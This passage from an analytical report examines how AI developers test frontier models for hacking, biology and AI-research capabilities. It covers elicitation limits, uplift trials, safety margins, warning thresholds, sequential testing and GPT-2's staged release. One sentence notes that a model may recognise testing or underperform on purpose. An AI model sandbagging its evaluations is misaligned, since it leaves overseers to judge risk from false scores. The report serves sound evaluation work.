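The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes a person only 12 hours. But the overall pattern makes sense, because an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and capability thresholds often concern these tasks. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

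For these results, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They raised the caps, had the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit more than one answer. Any competent attacker could copy these basic methods, so the researchers treat the results as a lower bound. In the hacking tests, they told the model when it had succeeded, but an attacker can usually see that too.

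Letting a model use more tokens is also cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a 50-million-token cap cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate exact success rates. Still, a company can't reasonably treat a score from a test with a low token cap as the limit of what criminals could get from the model if they could exceed it for about 10 dollars.

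A larger token budget doesn't always improve results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that much larger budgets made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, models answering medical questions stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that longer runs help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. It also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A developer that still uses a token limit it set two years ago, when extra tokens made little difference, may therefore be underestimating its models by more each year.

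Low scores can also have more mundane causes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites researchers who raised a model's score on a hacking test by 10 percent by installing software packages that the standard setup lacked. Early versions of a model can also do badly because their training is unfinished. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of a benchmark that is of little use until a model has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose, and so score below its actual ability.

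A test may be too easy to show how capable a model is. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of short hacking challenges. The suite had no harder tasks, so the results gave a fairly clear lower bound on the models' ability but no clear upper bound.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

A precise score from a test with no leaks and good elicitation can still be a poor measure of the danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison.

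*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and its partners ran in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Everybody had four hours of training in using language models.

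The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

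| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, the group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people in the whole trial finished.

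Hong and colleagues planned the trial for much higher success rates than they observed: about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

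The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that a model would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The clearest positive finding, that models helped with growing cells among people who attended nearly every session, also deserves less weight because it was one of about ten comparisons, and chance alone could easily produce one result that strong. The finding that the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked is harder to dismiss, although the steps are closely related and shouldn't count as 22 separate results.

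### Why both sides cite the trial

People who think AI companies exaggerate the biological danger can point out that the models made no significant difference in the trial, even though these models beat experts on written tests. The trial is evidence against the larger claims of danger. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the people with models, or about 21, would finish, but only 4 did. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk as a result.

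The gap between the computer-based and laboratory results is also too wide to be due to chance, since the laboratory interval ends at 2.62, just below where the computer-based one begins. The computer-based study measured accuracy and the laboratory study measured completed work, so a developer shouldn't use the first as a stand-in for the second.

People who are more worried reply that the trial didn't find a large effect but couldn't rule one out. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of those who had them never uploaded a picture to the model. A real attacker might have more practice and time, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate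 the real effect.

The most important disagreement is about what stopped the novices. Better models might not help much if the novices lacked hands-on skill, but could change the result quickly if the problem was bad advice from the models. The original data seemed to point to a lack of hands-on skill, at least for assembling DNA, where 56 of the people with models requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task.

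*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a new analysis of the participants' notebooks by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The notebooks show that many participants who had requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. Only 29 people had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step was 12 out of 29 (41 percent), not 12 out of 56 (21 percent).

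That 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better at the rest of the work. But the new analysis still makes the early results less reassuring. Choosing the materials was a purely computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The Frontier Model Forum describes a type of assessment that rules out danger by showing that a model can't remove some essential obstacle. A developer that had relied on hands-on skill as that obstacle would have misjudged where about half of the participants went wrong.

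This shows that the trial's result is a poor guide to the newer models a developer has to decide about, although nobody can tell from this how many would succeed with a 2026 model.

### Trials that finish too late

The Active Site trial fits Anthropic's complaint that stronger models come out before laboratory studies finish. Four new frontier models were released during the eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, successors to the Opus 4 that participants had used. METR notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch.

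A larger trial would make this worse unless it had more laboratory space. METR proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check what the quick tests mean. If novices' success in the laboratory rose along with some benchmark score, developers could trust that score more between trials. This would work only if the company can reverse the release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark cost, but a team of four spent more than a year on it.

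Forecasters can help interpret a trial's possible results in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high. After they saw the 2025 results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. Such agreement would help a company that has to defend a probability estimate, though the forecasters could still be wrong.

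### Which errors more data can cure

Adding more independent tasks or participants reduces random error. It also reveals most of the false alarms that come from running many tests, because a lucky result seldom repeats on new material. It can't fix leaked answers, weak elicitation, unfinished training or a test of the wrong skill. To fix those, the developer has to change the test or test a different version of the model.

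Until it does, it can still learn something if it knows whether the error raises or lowers scores. In the earlier example, the probability of danger was 0.5 percent before the test, and gated access was worthwhile above 1 percent. Weak elicitation would lower every model's score on that test, and leaked answers would raise it.

| Condition of the test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability after a clean result |
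|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 90% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Weak elicitation | 30% | 5% | 2.9% | 0.37% |
| Leaked answers | 98% | 60% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

When testers do a poor job of drawing out a model's abilities, a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities is stronger evidence than usual, because the model did well despite poor tools. A low score hardly changes the risk assessment. If the test answers leaked to the model, a high score no longer justifies gated access, but a low score is very reassuring because the model failed even with help.

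The developer with 12 successes out of 20 should therefore read the logs before it pays for more tasks. If the model looked up some of the answers, those successes don't count. If it was still making progress when it reached the token limit, the developer should raise the limit and run the test again. Five long attempts at each of the 20 tasks would cost about 1,000 dollars at AISI's average price. It is worth writing another 80 tasks to find out whether the model's success rate is above or below 50 percent only after these checks.

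## Warning levels and safety margins

Even a perfectly accurate test describes only the model as it was on the day of the test. Before the next test, outsiders may build better tools around that model, or the developer may train it further or finish a stronger successor. A developer that waits for a score to reach the dangerous level will therefore tend to act too late. It can act at a lower score, and the gap between that score and the dangerous level is its safety margin. A warning level is a lower score at which the developer starts closer study or preparation without restricting anyone.

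A hypothetical developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete, on its own, hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and it runs full tests every six months. If a model scores 39 hours in January, its successor may be well past 40 by March but won't be tested until July. Retesting every model before launch helps, but not with models the company already uses internally. After a test raises an alarm, the developer may still need months to build filters, monitoring or better security.

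### Sizing a margin

If a capability doubles every d months and the developer tests every t months, the capability grows between tests by a factor of

**2^(t/d)**

If scores double every 4 months and tests are 6 months apart, scores grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model that scores 14 hours today could have a successor that scores 40 hours by the next test, so the trigger should be no higher than 14 hours.

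The developer may also want time to build safeguards. If building them takes 4 months, the margin has to cover 10 months of growth, a factor of 5.7, and the trigger drops to 7 hours. The developer can instead keep the trigger at 14 hours and accept that it may have to hold back a finished model for up to 4 months.

The margin also has to allow for test error. Suppose scores are typically off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, or half a doubling. With a margin of 2.8, a model whose true level is exactly at the 14-hour trigger will score below it half the time and be missed. To catch that model 95 percent of the time, the developer has to add about 0.8 doublings to the 1.5 already allowed for growth, which raises the margin to 5 and lowers the trigger to 8 hours.

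Real errors can be much larger. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's suite had few very long tasks and that the model had nearly exhausted it. If the danger line were 40 hours, the interval would run from far below the 14-hour trigger to far above the line. Covering both the top of the interval and six months of growth would take a margin of a factor of about 16, which would put the trigger at two and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, would already have passed that trigger, at about five hours.

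A safety margin also does little to correct for a badly designed test. With the token limit that the UK AI Security Institute first used, a developer would have recorded roughly 2 hours, right at the trigger, for a 14-hour model.

### What a wider margin costs

Suppose the developer restricts every model that reaches its trigger. A 10-hour model is eight months away from the danger line and can safely wait for the next test. A 14-hour model isn't dangerous yet either, but its successor will be by then. With a typical error of half a doubling, the developer faces these odds:

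| Margin | Trigger | Chance of restricting a 10-hour model | Chance of overlooking a 14-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | Under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 2× | 20 hours | 2% | 84% |
| 2.8× | 14 hours | 16% | 50% |
| 4× | 10 hours | 50% | 16% |
| 5× | 8 hours | 74% | 5% |

A safety margin can also cause several false alarms in a row. Each doubling of the margin makes restrictions start four months earlier, so with a margin of 5 they start about nine months before any model is dangerous. A company that launched a model every two months would restrict four or five harmless models in that time.

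More accurate or more frequent testing would make the trade-off less severe. If the developer halved its typical error, a margin of 3.8 would be enough to catch the 14-hour model 95 percent of the time, and the chance of restricting the 10-hour model would fall from 74 to 36 percent. If it kept the original error but tested every three months, it could use a margin of 3 and restrict the 10-hour model only 20 percent of the time.

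It can also attach a milder response to the trigger. A 74 percent chance of an unnecessary alarm is acceptable if the alarm leads to two weeks of closer testing, but not if it leads to a year of gated access. So a wide margin makes sense for a warning level, and a narrower one for restrictions.

### Anthropic's sixfold margin

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured its safety margin in effective compute, which multiplies the growth in computing power used for training by the gain in the efficiency of the methods. For example, tripling both gives a ninefold increase. Anthropic required new tests after every fourfold increase and set a sixfold margin, which left a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) for everything else that could go wrong.

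Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, in the same update that replaced its preset tests with an affirmative case. According to the changelog of its current policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently "the precise buffer" required. Staff would instead informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

Nobody knew how to calculate the right margin, because Anthropic would have had to know how a dangerous ability grows with effective compute, and an ability like hacking may not grow smoothly. That uncertainty is a reason to make the margin wider. A rough sixfold figure, revised each year, would also have been easier for outsiders to check than an informal estimate.

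The same update extended the time limit between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led teams to test often rather than well. In the example above, that change is worthwhile only if the extra time cuts the typical error by about 60 percent. A cut that large is hard to achieve if the problem is random error, but the change was worthwhile if the teams used the time to find mistakes as large as the sevenfold one at the UK institute.

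### Google's alerts and OpenAI's assumption

Google DeepMind still uses warning levels, which it calls alert thresholds. Its reports on its own models show several that reached one:

| Model | Field of the alert | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Hacking | Google sped up its work on safeguards, since a later version might reach the critical level within months |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Google added safeguards as a precaution |
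| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Hacking | Google judged it below the critical level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Hacking | Google again judged it below the critical level |

Google released all four models. The alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked as a warning level should, because Google began preparing while it still believed the model was below the critical level. But by February 2026, models had been triggering the hacking alert for more than half a year. An alert that every new leading model triggers can't show how close the latest one is to the critical level, so Google needs harder tests above the alert level.

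In December 2025, OpenAI announced that, instead of waiting for a trigger, it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, so a warning level set anywhere between those scores would have given at most three months' notice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

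A standing assumption like this places little burden on the company when it requires only planning, and a bad test can't make it fail. However, it prepares the company for only one level, and planning for High does little to prepare for Critical, which OpenAI could not rule out for Astra eight months later.

### Warning levels for biological weapons

Warning levels are especially necessary in biology because nobody can ethically test the whole path to a weapon. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that they had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. It still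 added protections against both dangers.

A 2026 proposal would replace that kind of discretion with a rule. Companies would keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels below them, each linked to an obstacle that a model helps people overcome. The evidence would be measurable, such as how quickly people finish a step in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. Companies would commit to the levels and the responses before they saw any results.

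The argument for this is that the present thresholds favour a finding of "not crossed". To show that a model has crossed one, evaluators need evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single missing step. This is a fair criticism of a rule-in standard, though it applied less to the rule-out standard that Anthropic used from 2024 to early 2026.

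A simple example shows what the extra levels could add. Suppose making a weapon takes five steps and an attacker has a 20 percent chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. If a model raises the chance at two of the steps to 80 percent, the total rises sixteenfold but is still only about 0.5 percent. A trial of the whole process would produce about one success in 200 attempts, while separate trials of the two steps would show the change clearly with a few dozen people. If the next models also raised the chance at the other three steps to 80 percent, the total would reach about 33 percent.

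If one step in this calculation stays impossible, perhaps because the attacker can't get the materials, help with the other four adds no risk and the warnings would be unnecessary. To avoid such false alarms, companies would have to know which obstacles matter. They may not, since the first results of the Active Site trial made hands-on skill look like a bigger obstacle than it was.

The proposal leaves specialists to set the warning levels, which postpones the hardest part. Its trials would be slow if they had to detect modest changes, and publishing a precise list of obstacles could help an attacker. A company could keep that list confidential and still publish how many levels a model had reached and how the company responded.

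### A threshold that counts forecasts

All these margins depend on how fast AI improves. If AI sped up AI research, the doubling time in the hacking example could fall from 4 months to 2. The capability would then grow eightfold between tests instead of 2.8-fold, and the trigger would have to drop from 14 hours to 5, even with no allowance for error.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't require a test result. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second route, several things have to be true:

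- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also double the fastest it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

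Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. This takes much more than doubling researchers' output, because better methods are only one source of progress, alongside the computing power used for training, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by four to nine times at first, and by perhaps ten times to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find.

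In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown, because the trend might then continue at the same speed. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but progress wouldn't have accelerated.

That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But AI systems would produce half the progress at a company in this position, and the company would need to supervise them closely even if the overall pace never changed. The policy itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

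### From "less than 2" to "met"

METR (2026) complained in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic concluded in its August report that the threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

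METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

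A warning level at 1.5 would have avoided much of this argument. Both 1.97 and "less than 2" are compatible with a series of models that needs urgent attention, but if the only threshold is 2, both count as not reaching it.

METR then studied the acceleration itself, with access to internal data from August to October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, give the main figures:

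| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them |
| Index combining many benchmarks | 1.9×, with an interval from 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4× |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the benchmark figures much better than the overall judgment.

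The public figures alone don't establish a doubling. They also use a different baseline from the policy, which compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. METR compared the current pace with a 19-month period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included recent internal models, so public releases alone would have shown less of the acceleration.

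Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later the company agreed, though on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, which bases the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

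### Is a forecast weaker evidence than a test?

Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because benchmarks can reveal a speed-up late. Suppose progress doubles in speed, and the benchmarks are accurate only to within four months' worth of ordinary progress. The speed-up takes about four months to show, and by then the company has made eight months' worth of ordinary progress. The filing acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and that Anthropic has in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

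Forecasts have a mixed record, however. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest software task a model could complete half the time would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The forecasts for the Active Site trial, by contrast, greatly overestimated how many novices with AI models would finish. These few cases don't support adjusting forecasts up or down in general, but they suggest caution about predicting real-world danger from forecasts of better scores.

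A good test is usually stronger evidence than a forecast about whether a finished model is dangerous now. But a test of today's model isn't enough by itself to decide what to prepare over the next six months, because the developer also has to assume some rate of improvement. The margin of 2.8 is based on such an assumption, so it is a forecast too, but anyone can see the assumed doubling time and object to it.

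Anthropic's November forecast is much harder to challenge. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that Anthropic redacted forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic could publish a predicted range for its benchmark index six months ahead without revealing how it plans to reach it, and outsiders could then check whether the forecast was accurate.

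It is also unclear what the determination requires. The policy lists measures for this threshold, including a system to log all critical AI development work and check it for signs of sabotage. Anthropic's promise of outside review for redacted risk reports also depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic based its determination on future models and the overall pace, and has not said that any current model has crossed it. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications".

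## Provisional restrictions and how to confirm or lift them

One positive result from a mediocre test is a poor reason to cancel a launch, but it can be a good reason to run a second test and limit the model to a few hundred approved users until the second result comes in. If the first result was wrong, the company has lost some weeks of sales. Noisy results do much less damage when weak evidence can trigger only mild, reversible restrictions, and severe or lasting ones require stronger evidence. A restriction is provisional if the people who impose it also say how they will confirm or lift it.

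### A ladder of restrictions

In the earlier example, a year of gated access cost 200 million dollars and a year without any outside release cost 2 billion. Spread over shorter periods, those invented figures give a rough ladder:

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Further testing | Staff time and computing | A surprising result, or a score at a warning level |
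| Short delay, a few weeks at most | 38 million dollars a week | One positive result, if a better test will finish in time and the company can't yet gate the model or couldn't undo the release |
| Gated access with a review date | 17 million dollars a month | One positive result that puts the probability of danger at about 2% or more |
| No outside release | 170 million dollars a month | Several independent positive results or a direct demonstration, plus reason to think gated access isn't enough |

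A short delay is more burdensome per week than gated access, and it belongs on a lower step only because it ends soon. A company that can gate the model immediately should usually skip the delay, as OpenAI did when it first gave a small group access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

Some delays are so short that they need almost no evidence, because little is lost by waiting even if the chance of finding a problem is tiny. Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview suggested to Anthropic that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use an early version widely in February 2026, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done before.

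The top step, withholding the model, is much harder to justify because in the example it was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 45 percent. If the developer's initial estimate is 0.5 percent, three independent positive results would raise it to 31 percent, and a fourth would raise it to 67 percent. A single demonstration could replace all four results if safe models never produce anything like it, and the developer can then go straight to withholding the model.

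### Confirming an alarm

In the example, one alarm multiplied the odds of danger by 4.5 and raised the probability to 2.2 percent. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.125, because the test misses 10 percent of dangerous models and passes 80 percent of safe ones. A second, independent test moves the probability as follows:

- After another positive, the odds are 1/199 × 4.5 × 4.5, which is a probability of about 9 percent.
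- After a clean result, the odds are 1/199 × 4.5 × 0.125, or about 0.3 percent.

The second figure is below the 1 percent break-even for gated access, so the developer can lift the limit. It is also below the starting figure of 0.5 percent, because a clean result from this test is stronger evidence than an alarm.

The first test flagged 2,035 of the 10,000 models, and the second would clear about 1,600 of those. Four or five of the cleared models would be dangerous, with an expected loss of about $90 billion. But clearing the 1,600 would avoid about $320 billion in restriction costs, so the retest is well worth running.

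This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from answers posted online, and the second test draws on the same website. A safe model that has set off one false alarm then has a 60 percent chance of setting off another, instead of 20 percent. A second positive multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 3.3 percent instead of 9 percent. After a clean second result, the probability is about 0.6 percent.

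A retest can also be too weak to justify lifting a restriction. With the poor elicitation described earlier, a test caught only 30 percent of dangerous models and flagged 5 percent of safe ones. A clean result from that test would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 2.2 to 1.6 percent, so the restriction should stay. A useful second test needs new tasks from different authors and tools at least as good as the first team's. It also helps to run the test on weaker models that everybody considers harmless. If it flags them too, a flag is weak evidence of danger.

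A developer that wants to launch may be tempted to keep retesting until one result is clean. Even with this fairly good test, a dangerous model has a 52 percent chance of at least one clean result in seven tries. Counting every result corrects for this. After two positives and one clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous is still 1.3 percent, and a second clean result lowers it to 0.2 percent.

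### Testing until the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators don't have to decide in advance how many tasks to run. They can use a sequential test, which updates the likelihood ratio after every task and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test ammunition without using up more than necessary.

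Applied to the hacking tasks from the earlier example, it works like this:

1. The developer states the two possibilities. Here, a dangerous model solves 70 percent of the tasks and a safe one solves 50 percent.
2. It chooses the error rates it can accept, say 20 percent false alarms and 1 percent misses.
3. It turns them into two boundaries. The upper one is (1 − misses) / false alarms, or 0.99 / 0.20, which is about 5. The lower one is misses / (1 − false alarms), or 0.01 / 0.80, which is 0.0125.
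4. The ratio starts at 1. Each solved task multiplies it by 1.4 (70/50) and each failure multiplies it by 0.6 (30/50).
5. The developer restricts the model as soon as the ratio reaches 5 and clears it if the ratio falls to 0.0125. In between, it runs another task.

Five successes in a row are enough to restrict the model, while clearing it takes at least nine failures in a row. The developer with 12 successes in 20 would still be testing, with a ratio of 0.95, unless an early run of successes had already raised the ratio to 5. On average, the test needs about 19 tasks to catch a dangerous model and 37 to reach a verdict on a safe one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 55 tasks.

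The lopsided boundaries make sense only because gated access is a mild restriction. For a decision to withhold the model altogether, the developer might accept a false alarm rate of only 1 percent. The upper boundary would then be 99, which would take 14 successes in a row to reach. Wald's rule assumes that the tasks are independent, so a group of tasks that depend on the same trick can push the ratio past a boundary even though they amount to one piece of evidence.

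If researchers running a clinical trial without such a rule check the data five times and declare success whenever the result passes the usual 5 percent test, they have about a 14 percent chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Early results in trials therefore have to be much stronger to count as success. Under one common rule with five planned checks, success at the first check requires a result that chance alone would produce about five times in a million, while the threshold at the last is about 4 in 100.

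Committees that monitor drug trials are also cautious about stopping early for benefit because impressive early results tend to exaggerate the benefit, and because stopping usually means giving the drug to the comparison group, after which researchers can't learn much about slow side effects. They generally accept weaker evidence for stopping when the drug seems to be hurting people. Clearing a model for general release is more like stopping a trial because the drug works, since the company gives up some control over the model based on early evidence, while restricting access to it is more like suspending the trial.

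### When to lift a limit

A company should set the threshold for restricting access to a model higher than the threshold for lifting the restriction. Under the simple calculation, both would be 1 percent. But the estimate will move up and down as results arrive, and with a single threshold, customers would lose and regain access every few weeks.

The bar for lifting a restriction should also be higher than the bar for imposing one, because lifting it too early is harder to correct. If the company keeps the gate closed a month too long, it loses 17 million dollars but can still open it. If it opens the gate too soon, it can close it again but can't take back what people built with the model in the meantime. Another reason for the higher bar is that the company usually runs the retests itself and wants the model to pass.

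In the example, it would be reasonable to restrict the model above 2 percent and lift the restriction below 0.5 percent. After one alarm, an independent clean result (0.3 percent) would then lift the restriction, but a clean result from a test with the shared flaw (0.6 percent) would not. A much stricter bar for lifting it would be hard to defend, because a restriction imposed after one mediocre alarm shouldn't take years of research to remove.

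A company can also lift a restriction without learning anything new about the model. Better safeguards reduce the harm a dangerous model can do, defenders may fix the flaws it would have exploited, and once rivals sell something equivalent, the restriction prevents very little harm. These reasons mattered more than retesting in the two best-known cases.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI had a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse it, including writing misleading news, impersonating others and mass-producing spam or abusive posts. The company released a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

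The evidence of danger was weak, even for an early warning. GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and OpenAI reported no test of whether it would help a propagandist. The company wrote that it was not sure its decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which argues for releasing the model, notes that even OpenAI didn't claim to be confident about the danger. That is a weak objection to a restriction with a review date, though it would be a strong one to a permanent ban.

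OpenAI then published the model in stages of increasing size:

| Date (2019) | Largest published model | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Quality of the writing |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
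| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous size's |

Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people seemed to understand little about the technology. The researchers found very few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out.

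This was decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss such things in public, but poor evidence about governments and organised criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. The monitoring also covered only the smaller models, since the full one wasn't available to misuse. Meanwhile, the restriction was becoming less useful because other groups were replicating GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had done so.

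OpenAI reviewed its decision after six months, as promised, but it never specified what result would have led it to keep withholding the full model. In August, when it released the larger 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of that version could change its plans, without saying how much misuse. It also wrote that readers' trust in GPT-2's articles had made it more cautious. In November, OpenAI gave the credibility scores as a reason for release. Readers had rated the three largest sizes 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the full model scored only slightly higher than the next largest. By that reasoning, a company could release a model of any persuasiveness as long as each version was only slightly more persuasive than the last.

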